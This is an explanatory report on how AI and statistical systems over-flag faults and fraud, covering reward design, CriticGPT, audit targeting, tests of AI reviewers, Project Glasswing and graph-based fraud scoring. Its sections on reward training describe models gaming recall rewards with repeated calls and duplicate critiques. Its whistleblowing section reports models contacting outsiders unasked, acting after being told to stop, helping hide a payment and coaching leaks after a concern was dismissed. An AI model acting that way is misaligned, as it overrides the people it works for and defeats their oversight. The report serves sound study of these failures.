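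After 100 training steps, this model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Its recall was 98% and its precision 20%. On 97% of the 200 test questions, it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. The 18.33 figure doesn't quite match the stated allowance of 16 calls, or the roughly 15.7 calls per question implied by the recall and precision. It may include calls that the scoring left out. By either count, the model made five or six times as many calls as it needed.

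Replacing recall with F1 fixed the problem. Under three versions of an F1-based reward, the average number of calls fell to between 3.06 and 3.16, and the model always finished. The researchers' preferred version had a precision of 94% and a recall of 90%, about eight points below the recall-trained model's. The lower recall was clearly acceptable here, because the recall-trained model hardly ever answered a question. The comparison covers one benchmark and one model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

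F1 worked less well for Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They were training models to compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer, so that developers could use the verdicts to train other models. When such models picked the right answer, their critique was still flawed 20–30% of the time. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as human critics.

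The researchers first measured the match by recall, and the model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its results on outside tests got worse. The researchers then switched to an F1-based measure, but late in a longer training run the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its answers became very long, and its reward for critiques kept rising while its reward for picking the better answer fell. Presumably the language model that scored the critiques counted each copy as another match. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They gave no figures for either episode, so it's hard to know how severe the problem was.

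Recall had looked like a good choice before training. Wang and colleagues compared several measures on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. With the strongest scoring model, recall agreed with the labels 94% of the time, and the best F1 measure agreed 92% of the time. But those critiques came from a model that had not been trained to maximise recall. Training pushes a model towards whatever the measure overrates, so a measure that agrees with human labels on existing critiques can still be a bad training target.

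Training on F1 does not always lead to repetition. One of the chemistry rewards counted only distinct tool names, so repeated calls were not penalised, yet only 0.6% of that model's calls were repeats. However, the chemistry training was short, and the critiques began to repeat only late in a long run. A fraud model's reward could have a similar loophole if it counted five claims from one fraudulent household as five hits. A developer can close it by counting the household once.

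### Putting a price on excess

Some developers train models to answer open-ended questions by giving them credit for each item they cover on a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of items covered, which is a form of recall. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with FORK, which also measures precision, on medical questions with a small open model. FORK splits an answer into sentences and counts a sentence as correct only if it is both true and necessary.

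| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general rules | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage made the answers more complete but nearly four times as long, and a language model used as a judge almost always chose the answers from before the training. FORK kept most of the gain in recall and raised precision above its level before training. The judge rejected the coverage-trained model's answers less often on science questions, where it chose them over the original answers 39% of the time, compared with 62% for FORK's answers.

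The third row of the table suggests that adding a line to an over-flagging system's scorecard may not fix it. The two extra rules required the model to include only necessary and factually correct content, but most of the other rules rewarded adding more, and precision hardly changed.

FORK also deals with repetition. Each rubric item has one unit of credit, which is split among the sentences that address it. If two sentences make the same point, each gets half the credit and may no longer count as necessary.

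The balance between precision and recall also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of the two instead of the harmonic mean, precision rose but recall fell to 26.2%. Giving recall slightly more weight raised it to 35.8%, as high as under the coverage reward, with a precision of 49.0%. A much heavier weight lowered precision to 43.6% without improving recall, which was 35.5%.

A cruder remedy is to penalise the model directly for the number of answers it gives. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch videos of people and list the emotions they showed. The reward treated synonyms as one answer, so an extra synonym was not penalised, and an extra word might match the answer key. The model produced long lists of redundant words.

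The researchers tried three penalties for listing more emotion words than the answer key contained. If the key had three words and the model gave six, the strictest penalty cut the reward to 25% of its value, the middle one to 50% and the mildest to 61%. All three stopped the long lists. The accuracy score fell from 68.4 without a penalty to between 67.6 and 68.1, so the extra words had added very little to accuracy. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training. These penalties need an answer key that gives the true number of emotions. A live system has no such key, because nobody knows how many targets there are, so limiting its flags is a separate problem.

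Developers can also overcorrect. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied software that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. Here a flag means "this attempt succeeded", and a false flag teaches the agent to repeat a failure. They argue that once recall is high enough, trading a little of it for precision improves the agent's training. But among 1,409 test attempts, about half successful, GPT-5 with an older judging method had a precision of 89% and a recall of 10%. Such a judge is usually right when it approves an attempt, but an agent would learn little from it because it misses nine successes in ten.

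### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI faced this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Like other language models, CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. The model is long out of date, but its design shows how a developer can set the balance after training.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes the method. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 samples of critiques with highlighted problems, and chose the one with the best total of:

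score from the reward model + bonus × number of highlighted problems

The reward model was trained separately to estimate how good a critique was. A critique's total score was the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem it highlighted, real or not. Adding a highlight therefore raised the total unless it lowered the reward model's score by more than the bonus. With a higher bonus, the system would choose critiques that named more problems, including doubtful ones.

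OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* tested four settings of the bonus and used the second highest by default, which gave about four highlights per critique. The paper describes this as a way to balance "how aggressively we look for problems in the code" against invented bugs. Someone still had to choose the setting, but they could change it without retraining the model, and anyone who knew the formula could see what they had chosen.

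The method depends on the reward model recognising false alarms, which people had trouble doing. OpenAI acknowledged that data labellers sometimes made mistakes after seeing bugs that a model had invented. If those labels go into the next round of training, that training will reward the model for false flags. DWP runs the same risk with its caseworkers' refusals. When a user tells newer models to look for faults, their behaviour depends on the prompt as well as the training.

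### Training neutrally and adjusting afterwards

Most fraud models are classifiers, not chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. They output a probability of fraud for each case and learn by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for wrong probabilities. A developer who wants fewer missed frauds can weight the loss, for instance by making an error on a fraudulent claim count 99 times as much as an error on an honest one. Alternatively, the developer can train with equal weights and then lower the probability at which a case is flagged.

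Training a model on what its users care about can backfire. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to minimise a loss weighted by users' priorities with models trained without those weights. It found that the first group could do worse even when judged by the weighted loss.

The researchers tested a neural network that looked for diseases in chest X-rays and a model that sorted everyday images from two standard test sets. For the everyday images, they put extra weight on the class the model found hardest, which was cats in one set and maple trees in the other. They trained each version five times.

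| Class with 99-to-1 weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Improvement in loss | Improvement in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (abnormal shadowing) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
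| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Training neutrally and adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every row. The last column measures how good the final choices of class were by the user's own standards, and its gains were small or absent. The weighted loss for cats improved greatly, but almost no decisions changed because the model was already right about nearly all of them. Pneumonia is the strongest case for adjusting afterwards, since both measures improved noticeably.

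Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that the loss controls: what the model learns about each case, and what it does with that knowledge. Weighting gets the second right. If a case has a true probability q of being a target and errors on targets count w times as much, the output that minimises the weighted loss is:

output = w × q / (w × q + 1 − q)

With w = 99, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These outputs are nearly the same, so the model is rewarded little for learning to tell the two patients apart. Without weights, the best outputs would be 10% and 50%, and the model would be rewarded more for learning the difference. If only errors on patients with pneumonia count, the best output is 100% for everyone, which the model can produce without using the X-ray.

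This explanation may apply less well to rare targets. Weighting squeezes high probabilities together but spreads very low ones apart. For example, cases with true probabilities of 0.1% and 1% get outputs of 9% and 50%. The paper accepts that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and might work better where early learning is very easy. Many honest benefit claims probably have very low probabilities of fraud, so the X-ray result may not carry over to them. But pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of the training images, and weighted training still did worse.

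The models in the study chose among several classes, while a fraud detector usually has only two, fraudulent and honest. Earlier work on two-class problems found that it made little difference whether the costs were applied during training or afterwards, so the accuracy gained by adjusting afterwards could be negligible for an ordinary fraud detector.

The practical case for adjusting afterwards is stronger. The operator can change its mind about how serious a miss is without retraining, and the scores can still be read as the chance of fraud. After 99-to-1 training, a claim with a 1% chance of being fraudulent gets a score of 50%, which would badly mislead a caseworker who took it literally. An operator might also allow for the seriousness of misses twice, once in training and again in the cut-off. If it lowered the cut-off on those scores from 50% to 10%, the system would flag claims with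 little more than a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent.

Developers still need to account for the cost of misses. Autor and colleagues also tested neutral training without any adjustment, and by the weighted measure it did significantly worse than weighted training. A developer who trains neutrally and leaves the cut-off at 50% will miss most rare targets. With the 99-to-1 preference, the formula given earlier sets the cut-off at 1%, which works only if a case scored at 1% has a 1% chance of being a target.

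### What counts as a hit

All these rewards are based on a given definition of a hit. Changing that definition can change whom a system flags, even if the number of flags stays the same.

The algorithm that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to select tax returns for audit has historically been a classifier that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). An alternative is to predict how much tax is missing. Suppose one taxpayer has a 60% chance of having underpaid by $500, and another has a 20% chance of having underpaid by $50,000. A classifier ranks the first taxpayer higher, but a model that predicts dollars ranks the second higher because the expected loss is $10,000 rather than $300.

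The study compared the two approaches using IRS data from 2010 to 2014. Predicting dollars moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and increased revenue. The researchers also tried existing techniques for making algorithms fairer, which reduced some of the differences between income groups but made the model perform much worse. Changing what the model predicted improved both fairness and revenue more than applying these techniques to the original target.

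A larger study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025), found a similar problem with race. It examined audits for the 2014 tax year, using data on more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits (Stanford HAI, 2023). The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though its selection process did not use race.

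An important part of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low incomes. Elzayn and colleagues traced the gap within this group largely to an IRS policy of prioritising overclaimed refundable credits over other kinds of underpayment. The government pays refundable credits even to people who owe no tax.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if the algorithm targeted the total amount of underreported tax and the IRS still audited the same number of EITC claimants. Black taxpayers would make up a smaller share of those audited, and the audits would find more unpaid tax. Auditors would spend more time on business income and deductions, and less on whether claimants' children or other dependants qualified.

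Costs help explain the IRS's priorities. It conducts most EITC audits by post, which is cheap, while business accounts take more work. Elzayn and colleagues kept the number of audits the same in their comparison and found that each one would cost more on average, so an agency with a fixed budget would have to do fewer. It could instead maximise revenue per dollar spent on audits, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* warns that a narrow focus on return on investment can work against fairness between income groups, because people with low incomes are the cheapest to audit.

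## Testing how language models behave when told to look for wrongdoing or faults

Most operators of language models didn't train them and can't see what the training rewarded. They can still test whether a model reports problems that aren't there by giving it material with no problems and counting what it flags.

### A test with clean inputs

The test needs clean items, such as honest claims or working programs, and copies in which the tester has planted a known fault. The clean items give the model's false positive rate, and the planted faults give its recall. A careful version goes like this:

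1. Check the clean items beforehand, then read every flag the model raises on them, because some will turn out to be right.
2. Plant faults that range from subtle to obvious, and only a few per item.
3. Tell the model that it may report nothing. "List the problems in this claim" implies that there are some, so compare it with a prompt that accepts "no problems found" as a complete answer.
4. Vary the rest of the wording too, and run each version several times, because a model can flag an item on one reading and pass it on the next.
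5. Report recall and the false positive rate together, and calculate precision for the base rate the system will face in use.

The test also needs far more than 100 clean items. As with Tuteliq Detect, a model that flags none of 100 clean items could still have a false positive rate of around 3%.

Test items meant to be clean can also contain accidental defects. For one experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) assembled 74 small scientific results with no deliberate defects, each with its program, log and written report. A language model flagged 12 of them. Eight of those flags were correct because Dong had introduced defects by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. The other four rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that didn't exist. Counting all 12 as false positives gives a rate of 16%, while excluding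 the eight defective items gives 6%. Both the flags and the judgements of whether they were correct came from language models, so the number of correct flags is uncertain too.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. The researchers made four copies of each of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted no errors in one copy and up to four in each of the others, for a total of 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. A panel of language models from three companies decided which errors each review had caught.

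Six of the twelve systems were single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can also run programs. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, sends different kinds of claims to specialised checkers.

The study's "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's flags on the unaltered copies that the judging models and software classified as clearly false.

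| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Flags judged false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5–22.7% |
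| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | under 9% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | under 9% | 51.1% | 11.5–22.7% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | under 9% | 34.4% | under 10% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | under 9% | 73.3% | under 10% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | under 9% | not tested | not tested |

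The better systems did well. The remaining two were small open models that their developers had trained on reviews or to find errors in papers. They found under 3% of the planted errors and had the highest shares of false flags. Gemini with the one-sentence prompt raised few false flags but missed almost nine in ten errors.

Skepthical still raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges called only about three of them clearly false. Real papers contain mistakes and unclear passages, so a reviewer told to criticise one will usually find something. An editor would therefore learn very little from counting how many papers get a flag, and someone has to judge the flags one by one.

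The judges rejected 30% of Skepthical's mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of its flags about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of all false flags in both fields. However, Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to judge these flags, so a mistake by the checker could make a sound objection look false. The arrangement may also favour Skepthical. Authors should still have mathematics flags checked before rewriting an equation.

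A model can flag less and still find more errors. On unaltered machine-learning papers, the long instructions cut GPT-5.5's flags from 131 to 69 and its false flags from 12 to 9, while the share of planted errors it found rose by 17 percentage points. The percentage of its flags that were false went up only because total flags fell proportionally more than false flags.

### More flags than faults

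In another experiment by Dong, a model could have raised more flags than there were faults and still missed most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote solutions to short programming problems. Dong called a solution defective if it passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed a larger hidden set, and correct if it passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, then read each solution eight times without seeing the hidden tests. Dong counted a solution as flagged if Terra reported a fault serious enough to block it in any of the eight readings.

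GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0% of the defective solutions and 16.0% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Claude Haiku had produced 110 defective solutions and 910 correct ones. At these rates, Terra would flag about 179 of the 1,020 solutions. Of those, 33 would be defective, and Terra would miss the other 77 defective solutions. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did somewhat better with four readings, flagging 32.7% of defective solutions and 10.7% of correct ones.

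Repeated reading helped, since one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught only 10.7% of the defects. But pooling 20 readings from three models raised recall to 48.2% and the false positive rate to 36.0%. Compared with the original eight readings, recall rose by 18 points and the false positive rate by 20, so the additional flags were no better than picking solutions at random.

The low recall is partly due to the benchmark. Three models missed 57 of the defects on every reading, and two model raters judged that in 44 of these the written task didn't specify what the hidden tests required. The visible tests had also removed the easiest defects. Recall would probably be higher on ordinary code, where some faults are obvious.

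How an operator counts flags can affect the results more than which model it chooses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 3.6% of the defective solutions and 3.3% of the correct ones. When Dong counted every comment, including advice, those figures rose to 59.1% and 34.0%. An operator who counted flags this way would see about ten times as many false positives from the same model.

### How wording changes the result

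One sentence in the instructions can greatly change the number of flags. When Dong told the auditor to find what the visible tests didn't cover, recall rose by 30.9 percentage points and the false positive rate rose by 20.7. In a smaller experiment, a model revised its code once after reading the audit. The share of code that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the added sentence, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true gain could have been zero.

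The auditor also needs an accurate description of what it is checking. In an experiment on scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. It objected to some programs because they didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the prompt to focus on the single step. Recall fell to 72.8%, so an operator measuring only recall would have kept the original prompt, but the false positive rate fell to 36.0% and the likelihood ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.0.

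Models given the same instructions differ greatly in how much they make up. Dong gave two of them 140 clean tables of scientific data. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged four, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67. At least 48 of Haiku's flags included a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows or a report that a column was missing when it was there.

### Reviews that miss what people notice

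Coding agents read files of instructions, such as AGENTS.md, for working in a particular project. No test suite can show whether such an instruction is true or necessary, so reviewers have to judge. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that reviewers raised about changes to these files, and checked that the concerns were sound. They then had three AI products review the same 446 sets of changes.

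OpenCode found 3.9% of the concerns that people had noticed, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%. Brief dismissals explain only part of these low rates. They made up about a third of Codex's reviews, but the other two products wrote substantial reviews and still missed nearly all of the concerns. The products did best on facts they could check and very badly on whether a rule should exist at all.

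These percentages probably understate what the products can do. A review got credit only for repeating a concern that someone had already raised, so valid new objections earned none. The products also ran their standard review commands, and instructions written for these files might improve the results. In the peer-review study, longer instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate by more than 30 points.

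Yang and colleagues also give three examples of reviews that were confidently wrong, but they don't report how often this happened. OpenCode praised a file's "correct folder structure" when the file referred to a folder that didn't exist. Codex recommended the opposite of two decisions the author had already made. Codex and Claude Code both said that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support and told the author to update. Yang and colleagues call this an invention, but Java 25 is a real version that came out later, so the reviewers were wrong for the file's date but didn't make up a version. The false claims about Dong's tables are better evidence that models invent problems.

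### Models that report wrongdoing unasked

A model can also look for wrongdoing without being asked. In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, released Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by inventing a situation, playing the people in it and simulating the software the tested model can use. A third model scores the result. For its whistleblowing tests, Anthropic gave models a routine job at a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing among the files.

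Some models tried to report the organisation to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding more to a familiar kind of story than to the harm involved.

The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 had an average whistleblowing score of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 had about 0.25. A judge model assigned these scores, which are not the percentage of runs in which a model reported the organisation. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act on its own generally lowered scores the most, and GPT-5's fell below 0.05. Removing the wrongdoing also lowered scores, but by less.

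Anthropic accepts that such reports could in principle prevent serious harm. But it considers them generally inappropriate for current models, because these models often have incomplete information about a situation and misinterpret it, and because they could leak private information by mistake.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the tests to 181 scenarios, each run twice per model. OpenAI's GPT models had the lowest scores for "unprompted initiative", a wider category of drastic actions that nobody requested. Making the scenarios more realistic also made the evidence less prominent, and some models missed or ignored it, which is probably why this score fell for several models. A low score can therefore come from inattention as well as good judgement.

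In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional startup founder who paid himself $35,000 and understated the money left for investors. In one run, GPT-5.5, which was running on the founder's laptop, reported him to the lawyer handling the startup's closure and later warned investors even though he had told it to stop taking actions. In another run, it helped him hide the payment. The model's suspicion was correct, so the problem was how it responded.

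The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per model to estimate how often a behaviour occurred. They warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models, and that they had searched for scenarios likely to produce failures. The rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

Lynch and colleagues also found that models coached employees to disclose confidential information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude warned that a new Anthropic model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive reviewed the evidence, rejected the concern and told Claude to stop. Claude kept raising it and coached an employee on whistleblowing. An operator that relies on people to dismiss bad flags should test what its model does after they dismiss one.

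### Project Glasswing

The strongest evidence that a model can search widely and mostly be right comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities (software faults that an attacker could exploit). By late May, the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

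Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, carefully checked 1,752 of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. Claude had overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

By 2 November, the record had grown to 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gives priority to findings rated high or critical, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample. The confirmed findings also include bugs that had already been reported and bugs that a project is unlikely to fix. Anthropic knew of 629 patches, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

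Severity remains the weaker part of Claude's judgement. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted the high rate of confirmed findings because the public ledger listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This second comparison is weaker because the number of withdrawals is not a count of false findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry can be withdrawn because the issue was already known or because someone edited its details.

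These figures show that a model told to find faults can be right about nine times in ten across a very large search. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the scans missed.

### What happened at curl

curl is a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described a Mythos scan of its 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives that described limitations already set out in curl's documentation.

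The same report described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but that AI tools in general find security flaws far better than older code analysers.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that many in the industry drew a different conclusion and attributed the result to curl's robust security. Bayes' rule gives this explanation some support, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer vulnerabilities to find. But five findings are too few to show how much of the result came from the state of curl's code and how much from the model.

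A larger scan followed in November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the last report was completely wrong. Its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

| Findings checked | Number | Real fault of some kind | As serious as claimed |
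|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, to May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | 62.4% high or critical |
| curl, Mythos scan | 5 | 40% | 20% vulnerabilities |
| curl, OSS Scanner | 45 | 91.1% | 11.1% vulnerabilities |

The OSS Scanner's precision was therefore 91% if any fault counts as a correct finding, and 11% if only vulnerabilities count. Stenberg called the reports high quality but "way too eager" to label bugs as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so most of these claims were close to the threshold. In Glasswing, by contrast, the firms were checking findings that Claude considered serious.

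### What checking before reporting adds

In the May figures from Glasswing, checking 1,752 findings removed 165 false ones and lowered the severity of another 493 before they reached a maintainer as serious vulnerabilities. More than a third of the findings needed correction, even though the model had usually found a real problem.

A useful check uses evidence that the model didn't use the first time. Mythos reread curl's source code before calling its five findings confirmed, but three of them concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, so rereading the code couldn't settle them. Many of the OSS Scanner reports came with programs that reproduced the fault. Such programs can prove that a bug exists, but the curl team still had to decide whether an attacker could exploit it.

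Ordinary software can also do some of the checking. Dong used a program that traced every number in a scientific report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their sources and none of the clean ones, but it missed all 25 reports in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. A language model flagged 23 of those, usually by working out the answer again, though in two cases its reasoning was wrong. The two methods covered different faults, so discarding every flag the program couldn't confirm would have thrown away good findings.

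Checking a report takes skilled people, and if the finder doesn't do it, the recipient has to. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way. The 94.2% confirmation rate doesn't cover those reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that security reports from all sources were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and that verifying and fixing them took up almost all of every working day. Most were detailed and high quality, but someone still had to read each one.

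The best check is one that anyone can repeat, such as running a program again to see whether it crashes. Suspicions about people can rarely be checked this way. A benefit agency can compare the rent on a claim with the tenancy agreement, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the claimant meant to deceive. Glasswing's 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would be right about fraud.

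## Deciding whether suspicion may pass from one person to another

A single benefit claim seldom proves that the claimant meant to deceive. If five apparently unrelated claimants are all paid into one bank account, an investigator has a much better lead, which no single file would have revealed. Many operators therefore score people partly by their connections. This can expose organised fraud that other methods miss, but it can also flag thousands of people who have done nothing wrong and merely know a suspect.

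### How a score travels along links

The operator builds a graph, a network in which each person, account or claim is a node and each recorded link joins two nodes. It then marks the nodes it already knows about, such as confirmed fraudsters. Software passes a score from the marked nodes to their neighbours, then to the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until the scores settle or the software reaches a limit.

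The simplest version is label propagation. In a common form, the software repeatedly gives each unmarked node the average of its neighbours' scores, while the known cases keep theirs. A claimant whose contacts are one confirmed fraudster (score 1) and three cleared people (score 0) would get 0.25. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this works better when linked nodes tend to share a label, which is called homophily.

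Belief propagation starts with a probability for each node and a table of how often each kind of node links to each other kind. For every link, it calculates how much the evidence on one side should change the probability on the other, leaving out any evidence that came across the same link in the opposite direction. *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (2014) gives the example that if we know how most of Alice's Facebook friends vote, we can make a good guess about how she votes. Researchers have used the method to look for fraud and malware.

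Leaving out the returning evidence stops two claimants from raising each other's scores indefinitely. It doesn't fully solve the problem when three people all know one another, because evidence about one of them can pass through the other two, return to the first, and be counted again.

A graph neural network learns from past cases how to combine a person's own details with those of their neighbours. It might learn that a shared bank account matters a lot and a shared postcode hardly at all. But most fraudsters deal mainly with honest people, so a plain average over their neighbours can make them look honest. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (2023) warns that pooling neighbours indiscriminately makes fraud detectors worse. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes networks that keep both kinds of neighbour but learn to tell them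 apart.

### Offenders do cluster

There are good reasons to follow links between people. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) cites criminological research that found two-thirds of criminals work with others. Organised fraud in particular depends on accomplices who trust each other. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) found that fraudulent claims clustered in an insurer's network, and ranked claims by how closely they were linked to known fraud.

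An operator can test whether fraud clusters before it spreads any scores. The 2023 insurance paper does this with two ratios. Dyadicity is the number of links between fraudulent claims divided by the number expected if fraud were scattered at random. Heterophilicity is the same ratio for links between fraudulent and honest claims. Fraud clusters if dyadicity is above 1 and heterophilicity is below 1.

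A network can pass this test even when most of a target's contacts are innocent. Suppose 1% of people are targets, everyone has 40 contacts, and 5% of a target's contacts are also targets. Dyadicity is then 5 and heterophilicity is 0.96, so the network passes, although 38 of a target's 40 contacts are innocent.

The usual homophily ratio, the share of links that join two nodes of the same kind, would be even more misleading. It is 98% here because nearly all the links join two innocent people. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) uses a score that subtracts what chance would produce. That score would be 0.04 here, on a scale from 0 to 1.

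### How quickly suspicion wears off

Start with one confirmed target in that network. Two of the 40 direct contacts are targets on average. To work out the second hop, we also need the chance that an innocent person's contact is a target. Targets account for 1% of all the link ends, and 95% of their links go to the innocent 99% of the population, so the chance is 1% × 95% / 99%, or 0.96%. Someone two hops from the starting point is therefore a target with probability:

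(5% × 5%) + (95% × 0.96%) = 1.16%

Repeating the step gives 1.01% at three hops.

| Hops | People reached, at most | Chance that each is a target | Targets among them | Targets in a random group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.16% | 18.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 1.01% | 644 | 640 |

An operator could report that three hops from one fraudster had led to 644 others, but random selection from the same population would have found 640.

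Each hop multiplies the number of people by 40 and removes 96% of the remaining reason to suspect them more than strangers. The chance is 4 percentage points above the base rate at one hop and less than 0.01 percentage points above it at three.

Stronger clustering changes the picture a great deal:

| Share of a target's contacts who are targets | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
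| 5% | 5% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

In a tight ring, where half of each member's contacts are also members, the second hop is well worth following, and the third may be too.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts and that no two people share any. Real contacts overlap, so a search reaches fewer people than the table allows. In the tightest case they would have to overlap, because 13% of 64,000 is more than 8,000 targets and the 100,000 claims in the worked example contain only 1,000. Forty contacts isn't extreme, though. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* describes a network built from a month of transactions in a large app. It had over a million nodes and over 10 million links, or roughly 20 links per node, since each link joins two nodes.

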